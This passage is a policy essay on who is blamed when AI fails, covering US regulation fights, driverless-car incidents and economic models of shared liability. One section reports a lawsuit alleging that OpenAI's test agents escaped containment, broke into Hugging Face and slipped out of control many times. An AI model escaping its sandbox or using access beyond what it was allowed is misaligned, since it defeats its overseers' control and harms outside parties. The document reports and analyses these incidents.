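Pollsters have asked Americans which level of government should regulate AI, which is a different question from who is to blame when it fails. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in early 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 52% said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said the states should, and 33% were not sure. But *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, reports that voters trust the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one.

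Both results could be right, because someone might want national rules and still trust their own state more. But they show that the answer depends heavily on the wording, and a question about blame might give a third result. People most trust independent experts outside government and industry, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but voters could not remove such experts if they failed.

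The closest poll question to one about blame concerns the president. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 67% of American adults disapproved of how Donald Trump was handling AI. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the federal government to keep AI under human control. If an AI system caused a disaster, many Americans would probably blame the president first, as the less politically informed residents of Louisiana did after Katrina. The poll does not show how much they would also blame a governor, a mayor or a company.

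### Which findings are likely to apply to AI

The influence of prior loyalties probably carries over to AI best, because researchers have found it in so many settings. Eurosceptics would be quick to blame Brussels for a failure under the AI Act, and EU supporters to blame the national authority. In the United States, partisan disputes over AI law give voters similar cues. When Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled each of eight issues better than Trump, the gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, but still 65 points.

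Citizens are likely to be more confused about who is responsible for AI. If people in euro countries could barely tell who set interest rates after ten years, few will know how the AI Act divides duties between the AI Office and national authorities. Some questions about who does what have no answer yet, because the division was still unsettled in June and many states were late in naming their authorities. A survey like Wilson and Hobolt's would therefore have trouble finding experts who agreed on the right answers.

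Job titles may help citizens less after an AI failure than they did after Katrina. Most Americans have some idea of what a governor does, but a European can learn almost nothing from the name "market surveillance authority" about who should have checked a hiring system. A short description of each body's duties might work better, though newspaper readers may not get one. People will most likely blame the body they have heard of, or the one that visibly ran the system.

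Public dispute could improve people's knowledge of who is responsible for AI, as it may have improved their knowledge of the EU. So far, much of the argument in Europe has been about whether the AI Act costs too much, so people learn that the Act exists but not who enforces which part of it. They would probably learn more from the inquiries and accusations after a serious failure, but by then many would already have decided whom to blame.

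The studies of Katrina and the EU also asked people to choose among governments or public officials. When AI fails, people can blame a company instead, as several critics of Grok's images did, so some voters may never ask which government should have prevented the failure.

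## AI rules in the United States: federal, state and city governments

American voters will struggle to tell which government should have prevented an AI failure. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so federal agencies apply older laws in their own fields, and several states have written new ones. President Donald Trump and some members of Congress want to stop the states from doing so. Politicians are therefore arguing about who should oversee AI, as well as who has neglected to.

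### The powers of each level

Congress could regulate AI under its constitutional power over commerce between the states. If a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law wins, and Congress can also forbid the states to legislate on a subject at all. Lawyers call both pre-emption. States have a general power to protect their residents' health, safety and money, except where the Constitution or a federal law limits it. Cities have only the powers that their state gives them.

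A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. An order directs federal agencies, which can override state law only where Congress has given them that authority. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues for this reason that neither the president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

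State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, can also sue AI companies under general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. These laws predate modern AI and do not mention it, so a federal bill aimed at AI laws might not affect them.

Some cities have made rules for private companies. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for bias, and began enforcing the rule in July 2023. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking it. The state comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. California has objected to federal pre-emption of state AI rules, but it bars its own cities and counties from making new rules on how AI developers manage catastrophic risks.

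### What three states require of frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The laws mainly address rare disasters, not everyday harms such as a wrong benefit decision. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

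| Law | Applies from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

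The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened its register and would fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation. California's maximum is $1 million for each violation. Both states impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A safety framework is a company's written plan for testing its models and limiting their dangers. Under California's SB 53, the state can fine a developer for breaking its own plan. This gives prosecutors something definite to cite after a failure, but the company still largely sets its own standard. Illinois is the first state to require outside auditors, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

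Neither California nor New York approves models before release, so their officials cannot be accused of letting a bad product through, as the regulator in the invented city was. People could still ask why nobody acted on an incident report.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring became the test case in court, according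 to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

The most serious attempt in Congress came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face an audit every six months.

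House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though a Democrat had co-written it. Labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that takes its audits and transparency reports from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

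As of December 2026, no Act of Congress overrides the state laws on frontier developers. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks Democratic control could also bring a federal standard.

### One rulebook or several watchdogs

Trump argues that federal law should pre-empt state AI rules because 50 different sets of rules would slow companies down and help China. Obernolte has argued for some time that Congress should decide which AI questions belong to the federal government and which to the states. Their argument is mostly about efficiency, but pre-emption would also affect who is blamed. If one federal body were responsible for overseeing frontier developers, journalists and voters would know whom to question after a disaster, and that body could not claim that California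 was responsible. Powell and Whitten's research on clarity of responsibility suggests that voters would also find it easier to punish the government in charge.

This works only if the federal body exists. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the ten-year ban, objecting that the House offered no rules to replace the ones it would block. Had the ban passed and an AI system then caused a disaster, a governor could have said that Congress had forbidden the state to act. Members of Congress could have said that no federal regulator had failed, because they had never created one. Both statements would have been true, and no government would have had the duty to prevent the disaster.

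Obernolte and Trahan's draft is less open to this objection because it combines the ban with federal duties. How well it worked would depend on the officials who enforced it. When the White House announced an agreement with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president said the administration would rather work with them than regulate them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been reporting informally to a White House office. If there is only one watchdog and it comes under political pressure, no other can take over.

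Defenders of state laws want to keep several regulators for that reason. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, his office said the law filled a gap left by the federal government. Overlap also helped in the New York hiring audit, where the state found what the city had missed.

Newsom's explanation can also serve as an excuse, because when state and federal responsibilities overlap, a governor can blame Congress for whatever the state law leaves out. An American voter would need to know about a state law, a stalled federal bill and an executive order to judge who had failed.

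Having no duty at all seems more dangerous than having overlapping laws, under which a citizen may complain to the wrong office but a right one exists. A ban on state laws without federal rules would leave citizens with no right office to complain to.

### Driverless cars in San Francisco

Driverless cars in California involve three levels of government. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test and operate them on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, does not approve cars before they go on sale but can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. Cities issue no permits, although their buses, police and fire engines share the streets with the cars.

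In 2023 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, were running driverless taxis in San Francisco. City officials complained that the cars stopped in traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. The fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year by August, and its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the cars were "not ready for prime time".

The commission voted 3–1 on 10 August to let both companies charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had worked as a lawyer for Cruise. David Chiu, the city attorney, asked the commission to reconsider. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to a DMV request to halve its fleet.

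On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

The DMV said Cruise had first shown it only the part of the video before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had played the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had tried to play regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

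Federal action came later. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in 2024 for incomplete reports on the crash. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### Who took the blame for allowing the cars

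San Francisco's officials blamed the state. They had warned the commission, which overruled them in August 2023, and in December the city sued to have a court review the decision. This fits Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl's expectation that politicians prefer to blame another level of government. The complaint was also fair, because the city had no power to keep the cars off its streets. But its warnings had mostly been about blocked roads and fire engines, not about a car moving with a person trapped beneath it.

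The state agencies blamed Cruise. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company dismissed nine other managers in December. The heads of the two state agencies kept their jobs. Cruise's lack of openness probably helped them, since a misled regulator looks more like a victim than a careless supervisor. But the DMV issued its permits and the commission voted before Cruise misled anyone about the October crash.

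The permits made California's officials easier to blame than Arizona's had been after the Uber crash in Tempe, because Uber had needed no such approval there. The DMV could also withdraw the permits, and it did so 22 days after the Cruise crash.

California used its powers again on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Several of the cars had entered a freeway construction zone that was closed to traffic, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding traffic back. *Fortune* reported that month that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026. California's order thus affected passengers in states that had not issued one.

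Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything. It also cited its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That record is a good argument for allowing the cars on the road, but the state was concerned that they had ignored a closed road and the police, which drivers must obey however good their records are.

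By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to the car news site Carscoops. Its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. As with Cruise, the state blamed the company in its order, and the officials who had let the cars onto freeways appeared as the ones stopping them.

### California's case against OpenAI

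In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The states responded first, and officials from both parties took part. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a group of 15 states (City & State PA, 2026) that demanded answers from OpenAI. Alabama's Republican attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

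California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, opened a formal investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena at the end of September. He sued on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he makes four main allegations:

- *The attack was foreseeable.* OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also left out or removed protections that it builds into its public products.
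- *OpenAI missed the signs.* In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or overlooked evidence that agents had already got out. It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- *OpenAI misled the public.* It had promised strict control and constant monitoring during testing but did not follow its own policies.
- *The attack was not a one-off.* OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It has not given the state details of all the incidents.

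The last allegation is the hardest to interpret, because "lost control" could cover anything from a brief lapse to a serious attack. The claim that the attack was foreseeable matters more for blame. OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and Bonta cites those warnings as evidence that the company knew the danger. Matthias's responsibility gap might be a defence if nobody could have predicted this kind of failure, but OpenAI had described it in advance.

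Bonta sued under two general laws, the state's ban on unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance. The first allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the second lets officials act against conduct that endangers the community as a whole. Public nuisance suits against companies have a mixed record. California courts held former makers of lead paint responsible, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, saying that nuisance law did not cover the company's conduct.

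SB 53 had been in force for six months when the break-in happened, but the complaint's first page names two other laws. SB 53 defines most critical safety incidents by deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, and the break-in injured nobody. It may still matter to the suit, because a claim of unfair business practices can rest on a breach of another law. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have frozen SB 53, but it might not have blocked the suit, because the two laws named are general and do not target the development of AI models.

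### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its cooperation with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

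Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry. By September, Anthropic had also disclosed an AI hacking incident, which CBS News called the fourth of its kind. But his reply resembles Gavin Williamson's argument that all four nations of the United Kingdom had chosen the same way to grade exams. Other companies may also struggle to control AI agents, but the suit concerns OpenAI's own decisions about what to test, where and under whose supervision. The court has not yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

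Bonta has himself been blamed over OpenAI. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged him to revisit the agreement that had let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit business. They said it did not adequately protect the company's charitable mission (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Suing OpenAI distances him somewhat from that decision, but there is no public evidence that this was a motive, and the alleged facts would give any attorney general a reason to sue.

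### What federal bodies have done

The White House said in July that it was monitoring the Hugging Face break-in, according to Revell (2026) in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The FBI declined to comment. A month before the break-in, Trump had asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Such a check might not have helped, because one of the models involved was still being tested by OpenAI. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

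In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation in September and asked OpenAI for internal communications by 1 October. He accused the company of withholding important details and of giving the outside investigators too little access. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) quotes his question to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess OpenAI's models.

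Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have failed in Congress over the years.

It is odd for a senator to ask a company Hawley's question, since Congress could answer it by passing a law. OpenAI can also put the same question to Congress. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive federal bill that Congress has not passed. For now, states are trying to settle who is liable, and in California a judge will have to decide using laws that were not written for AI.

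## Why shared blame can reduce spending on safety

A company has to decide how much to spend on preventing failures without knowing whether a court will hold it liable. Its managers will probably consider how much of the blame they would bear. If a model developer, a vendor, a customer and a consultant would share the blame, each may spend less because it thinks another has more to lose.

Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in workplaces, computer networks and accident law. Their models deal with pay and penalties rather than public blame, and only a few concern AI, so most of this section extends general theory to AI failures.

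### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Blame is costly to the actors who receive it. Politicians lose votes, managers lose their jobs, and companies lose customers or pay compensation.
2. The total blame for a failure is roughly fixed, so every additional target leaves less for the others.
3. Actors foresee this when they decide how much to spend on safety.
4. One actor's safety work can replace another's.

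If all four premises are true, an actor that expects a small share of the blame gains little by preventing a failure and can hope that somebody else will do the work. Total spending then falls and failures become more common, even if each actor makes a sensible decision given what it expects to lose. Evidence is needed to establish whether real companies and officials behave this way, but a small model shows how much the result depends on each premise.

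### A model with numbers

Suppose the invented city's fraud checker has a 50% chance of sending out a wave of false accusations if nobody does any safety work. The failure would cause a loss of €100,000, and the total blame, counted in money, would also be €100,000. Four actors could make the failure less likely: the company that trained the underlying model, the vendor, the consultancy that installed the system, and the city.

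A unit of safety work, such as testing the software on people who share a name, costs €10,000 no matter who does it. Each unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk of failure. With X units in total, the probability of failure is 0.5·e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

An actor that expects a share s of the blame will compare the price of more work with the blame it would avoid. In thousands of euros, its expected blame is 100 × s × 0.5·e^(−X), or 50·s·e^(−X). A little more work reduces this amount at a rate of 50·s·e^(−X) per unit, so the actor keeps spending until the saving has dropped to the price:

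50·s·e^(−X) = 10

The probability of failure is therefore 0.1/s, where s is the actor's share of the blame, provided that share is at least 20%. Below 20%, even the first bit of safety work costs the actor more than it saves, so the actor does none.

| Actors sharing the blame equally | Share of each | Total spent on safety | Probability of failure | Safety spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
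| 1 | 100% | €16,100 | 10% | €26,100 |
| 2 | 50% | €9,200 | 20% | €29,200 |
| 4 | 25% | €2,200 | 40% | €42,200 |
| 5 or more | 20% or less | Nothing | 50% | €50,000 |

A party that bears the whole loss spends the right amount on safety, because it weighs that loss against the whole cost of preventing it. When four parties share the loss equally, they spend €13,900 less on safety in total, but the expected loss rises by €30,000.

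When shares of blame are unequal, the largest one determines how likely failure is. If the public puts 70% of the blame on the vendor and 10% on each of the others, the vendor does all the safety work and the probability of failure is about 14%. Blaming many parties therefore does little harm to safety as long as one of them expects most of the blame.

When one party takes all the blame, it also matters which party it is. If the public blamed only the city's caseworker, a unit of safety work might cost her more than the €50,000 of expected blame she starts with, because she would have to repeat the vendor's testing by hand. She would then do no safety work, and the probability of failure would stay at 50%. A moral crumple zone, where blame falls on a person who had little control over the system, can therefore be as bad for safety as diffuse blame.

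### Why it matters that the total is fixed

If the public blamed each of the four actors for the whole €100,000, each would want the risk to fall to 10%, and it would. The work would cost no more than if only one actor were blamed for the whole amount, since any of the four could do it or they could split it.

The theory behind this comes from *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982), which studied groups whose members share what they produce when nobody can see how hard each of them works. A member who works harder bears the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. In a team of four that splits its income equally, an hour of work that costs a worker €10 and earns the team €30 brings that worker only €7.50, so the worker doesn't do it.

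No sharing rule can make every member of a team work as hard as they should if the members always divide exactly what the team has earned. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. Suppose a rule did this for a team of four. Each member would then have to lose at least as much pay by slacking as the saved effort is worth to them. At the right level of effort, a little slacking saves effort worth about as much as the output it destroys, say €100. Since nobody can see who slacked, the rule has to cut everyone's pay by €100 whenever output falls by €100, a total of €400. But members who divide exactly what they have earned can lose only €100 between them, so no such rule exists.

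Holmstrom's solution is to stop dividing the team's output exactly among its members. The team can promise each member a bonus if it meets its target and nothing if it misses, and let an outsider keep whatever is left over. Blaming each of four actors for the whole of the same €100,000 loss has an equivalent effect, because the penalties total €400,000.

The argument therefore depends most on the premise that the total blame is fixed. This premise is most plausible for compensation, since a court will not normally award a victim four times the loss. It is less plausible for reputation, because readers who think worse of the vendor need not think better of the city.

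Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a study of computer systems that several people maintain, shows what happens when blame is not divided. Each person in the model loses a fixed amount if the system fails, however many others lose too. People still rely on one another's work and do less than would be best for the group. But when reliability depends on their total effort and everyone is alike, adding a member leaves the system exactly as reliable as before. In the model of the fraud checker, risk rises with the number of actors only because each new one takes away part of the others' blame.

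### Uncertain blame and vanishing blame

Actors seldom know their share of the blame in advance. They may expect the public to blame only one of them. If each of four actors has a one-in-four chance of taking all the blame, its expected blame is the same as under an equal split, and a company that cares only about this average will behave the same way in both cases.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmstrom's result no longer holds if team members dislike risk enough or can lose enough. A team can then get everyone to work hard by threatening to punish one randomly chosen member, the "scapegoat". Threatening a "massacre", in which all members but one are punished, works in even more situations. Rasmusen quotes Mark Twain, who believed that France had few railway accidents because someone was always punished for them.

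The threat of random punishment may work better on a minister or an executive, who has one career, than on a large company that can absorb a bad year. It is also morally objectionable, because it works whether or not the person punished did anything wrong. Rasmusen notes that better information about who slacked would make the punishment less random.

Total blame can also shrink as the number of possible culprits grows. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) describes a model in which a manager sees that a team has failed but not who did what, and does not want to punish an innocent person. Success requires work from more than one member, and any of them could have taken charge. If the manager has made the whole team responsible, she cannot tell who should have stepped forward, so she blames nobody. The members foresee this, so none of them steps forward.

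Naming one person in advance solves the problem only if the manager cannot blame the others. If she could, she would again be unsure whom to punish. Holmstrom's solution makes everybody suffer for a failure, whereas Li and Schnedler's protects everybody except the named person. The solutions differ because Li and Schnedler's manager is reluctant to punish people without evidence that they were at fault. Newspapers often blame people on thin evidence, but a court that wants proof of individual fault is closer to Li and Schnedler's manager, and it will find little proof when an AI system has many contributors and poor records.

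### When the weakest safeguard decides

The argument also assumes that one actor's safety work can replace another's. Varian uses the defence of a city to compare three possibilities. If the strength of a wall depends on everyone's combined labour, their efforts add up, as in the model so far. If attackers will come over the lowest point of the wall, only the smallest effort counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

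When companies share access to a sensitive database, its security depends on the least careful company, because a thief needs only one careless password. Suppose the four actors must each protect the fraud checker in this way, so that the probability of failure is 0.5·e^(−m), where m is the least work any of them does. Raising m by one unit now costs €40,000, because all four have to do it. The four together do best at m = 0.22, which leaves the probability of failure at 40%.

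Equal quarter shares of the blame are enough to reach the same level, m = 0.22. Each actor faces €25,000 of blame and wants to work until 12.5·e^(−m) = 10. Dividing the blame doesn't reduce work here because each actor also pays only a quarter of the cost.

The actors may still fail to reach the highest stable level of effort. If three of them do nothing, the fourth gains nothing by working, so doing nothing is also stable, as is every level in between. Varian expects people to settle on the highest level because they all prefer it. That seems reasonable for four companies that can talk to each other, but less so for strangers in a long supply chain.

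Heavier blame makes matters worse in this case. If the public blames each of the four actors for the whole loss, each is willing to do 1.61 units of work as long as the others do the same. The probability of failure falls to 10%, but the work costs €64,400. With the remaining expected loss of €10,000, the total is €74,400, compared with an expected loss of €50,000 if they did nothing. Putting all the blame on one actor also fails unless that actor can pay or force the other three to work, because they otherwise have no reason to do anything.

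AI systems combine both patterns. Extra testing by the vendor can make up for some of the testing that the model's developer skipped. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single actor has all of the relevant knowledge, since users know best how they will use a system, while its limits and failure modes may be known only further up the supply chain. A hospital cannot test for a flaw it has never heard of, and a developer cannot check how nurses read the screen, so each needs a reason to do the work that the other cannot.

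Adding another checker may not help either. Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that a system with more backup can be less reliable, because each person relies on the others. In the invented city, the caseworker may confirm a flag quickly because the regulator approved the software, and the vendor may test less because a caseworker will see every flag.

### Developers move before deployers

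So far, the actors have chosen at the same time. In practice, a developer finishes its model before a deployer adapts it. Varian shows that safety is either the same or worse when one side chooses first and the other can see that choice.

Suppose that in the first model only a developer and a deployer share the blame, with 60% falling on the developer and 40% on the deployer. If they choose at the same time, the developer does all the safety work and the probability of failure is about 17%. If the developer moves first, it can do nothing, and the deployer will work until the risk falls to 25%. That leaves the developer with €15,000 of expected blame. Doing the work itself would cost it €11,000 and still leave €10,000 of expected blame, a total of €21,000. The developer therefore does nothing, and the risk is 25% instead of 17%. If it bore 70% of the blame, it would do the work even when moving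 first.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find a similar effect when a regulator sets a minimum standard only for deployers. For example, without regulation, a developer might bring a product to a safety level of 5 and a deployer might raise it to 8. A regulator then requires deployers to reach 7. The developer can cut its safety work to almost nothing, because the deployer must still reach 7 to sell the product. The final level is 7 instead of 8, and the deployer pays for nearly all of it. In their model, suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off, since each can rely on the other's contribution.

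*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice. Accidents hurt the firms directly, but the provider gains from safety only by charging more for a safer model. Because it bargains with each firm over the fee, it keeps only part of the benefit and may spend too little on safety. The firms generally spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals.

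In Tsoy's model, deployers also cut their own spending when the provider spends more, as the fourth premise says, but never by so much that total safety falls. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect and points out that Laufer and colleagues use a simpler cost function and leave out competition between deployers. The disagreement shows that such results are sensitive to assumptions. Tsoy's results also apply only to everyday errors, because the model excludes catastrophic risks.

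### What accident law adds

Economists who study accidents caused by several parties also ask whether sharing legal damages reduces spending on safety. Their answer depends on whether a party can avoid liability by being careful.

Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm even if it was careful, and sharing that liability can weaken its incentive to take care. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014) gives an example of two manufacturers that each make one part of a product. Each part has a two-thirds chance of being defective if its maker is careless and a one-third chance if its maker is careful. Taking care costs each manufacturer 16, and a customer loses 90 if both parts are defective.

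Suppose care costs each of two makers 16. The expected harm is 40 if both are careless, 20 if one is careful and 10 if both are. The first maker's care prevents 20 in harm and the second's only 10, so exactly one maker should take care, but neither wants to be the one. If both are careless, each expects to pay 20. A maker that switches to care pays 16 for it and, if the court sets shares by the risk each created, a third of the remaining harm, or about 7. That comes to about 23, so it stays careless.

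Sharing by fault can also cause too much care. Suppose a single defective part is now enough to hurt the customer, and the other numbers stay the same. The expected harm is 80 if both makers are careless and 50 if both are careful. Adding the cost of care to that 50 brings the total to 82, so care by both is not quite worth it. But a maker that takes care also shifts part of the bill to the other, so each takes care whatever the other does. Companies trying to look less guilty than their partners may likewise spend money on whatever an investigator is likely to notice.

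Under negligence, a party that meets the required standard of care pays no damages. Guttel and Leshem give the example of two parties that can each take proper care for 20. If neither did, a court would split a harm of 100 so that one paid 90 and the other 10. The party facing 90 therefore takes care. The other would then owe the full 100 if it did not take care, so it does too, despite the unequal split.

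By analogy with negligence law, a long supply chain need not weaken incentives if the public blames only those who fell short of a known standard, and blames them for the whole harm. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) shows that negligence rules deter too little if a careless firm pays only in proportion to its own part in the harm, leaving the victim to bear a careful partner's share.

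Such a standard hardly exists for the newest AI products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the person who approves an AI agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. It applies a rule from accident economics: any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in safety. It adds that no country has yet deliberately allocated liability for such systems.

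### When a firm could never pay for the harm

All these models assume that an actor can pay for its share, but some AI failures could cost more than a company is worth. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. Similarly, a power company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on its safety.

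The cap also changes the effect of sharing blame. If the loss in the first model rises from €100,000 to €1 million and everything else stays the same, a single firm that could pay in full would reduce the probability of failure to 1%. A firm with only €100,000 to lose would act as if the loss were still €100,000 and reduce the probability only to 10%.

If four such firms share the blame equally, each one's share is €250,000, which is still more than it has. Each therefore expects to lose everything, just as it would alone, and the probability of failure stays at 10%. Sharing the blame raises that probability only when there are more than ten firms. With twenty, each expects to lose €50,000, and the probability rises to 20%.

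For the largest disasters, spreading blame over a few companies may make little difference, because each would be ruined anyway. The bigger problem is that ruin is a small penalty compared with the harm. A developer just above the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 could owe about two years' revenue for the smallest financial loss that the law counts as catastrophic. Blame without liability has a similar limit, because losing a job is the same penalty for a chief executive however great the harm.

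One firm's insolvency can also lead another to spend less on safety. Kornhauser and Revesz consider two firms that pollute the same landfill, one of which has no money. If the law lets the victim collect everything from the other firm, that firm is liable for all the damage. A rich firm will be more careful, but a firm of moderate means may decide that an accident would ruin it however careful it is, and stop taking precautions. They call this a "domino" effect, and show that in such cases it can be better to charge the second firm only for its own share. A small AI vendor whose developer or customer has gone bankrupt might reason in the same way.

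Insurance could help, but the firms that most need it, those with few assets relative to the harm they could cause, have the least reason to buy it. Shavell notes that someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Insurance can also make people less careful if the insurer cannot see what precautions they take. An insurer can check whether a plant has a safety device more easily than whether its staff are well trained, and much AI safety work looks more like training. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may also keep firms with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

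### Why regulators are different

A regulator pays for little of the safety work itself. It decides whether others may sell a product and what they must do first. It can err by allowing something harmful or by blocking something useful. The public can usually see the first mistake, but the people a blocked product would have helped rarely know who they are, so they seldom complain. Weaver's negativity bias makes this difference larger.

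Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve an AI system that detects tumours. There is a 90% chance that it works and saves 10 lives, and a 10% chance that it fails and causes 30 deaths. On average it would save nine people and kill three, so the regulator should approve it. But suppose the public assigns the regulator one unit of blame for each death the system causes and only a tenth of a unit for each death that approval would have prevented. Approval then brings an expected 3 units of blame and refusal 0.9, so a regulator who wants to avoid blame will refuse.

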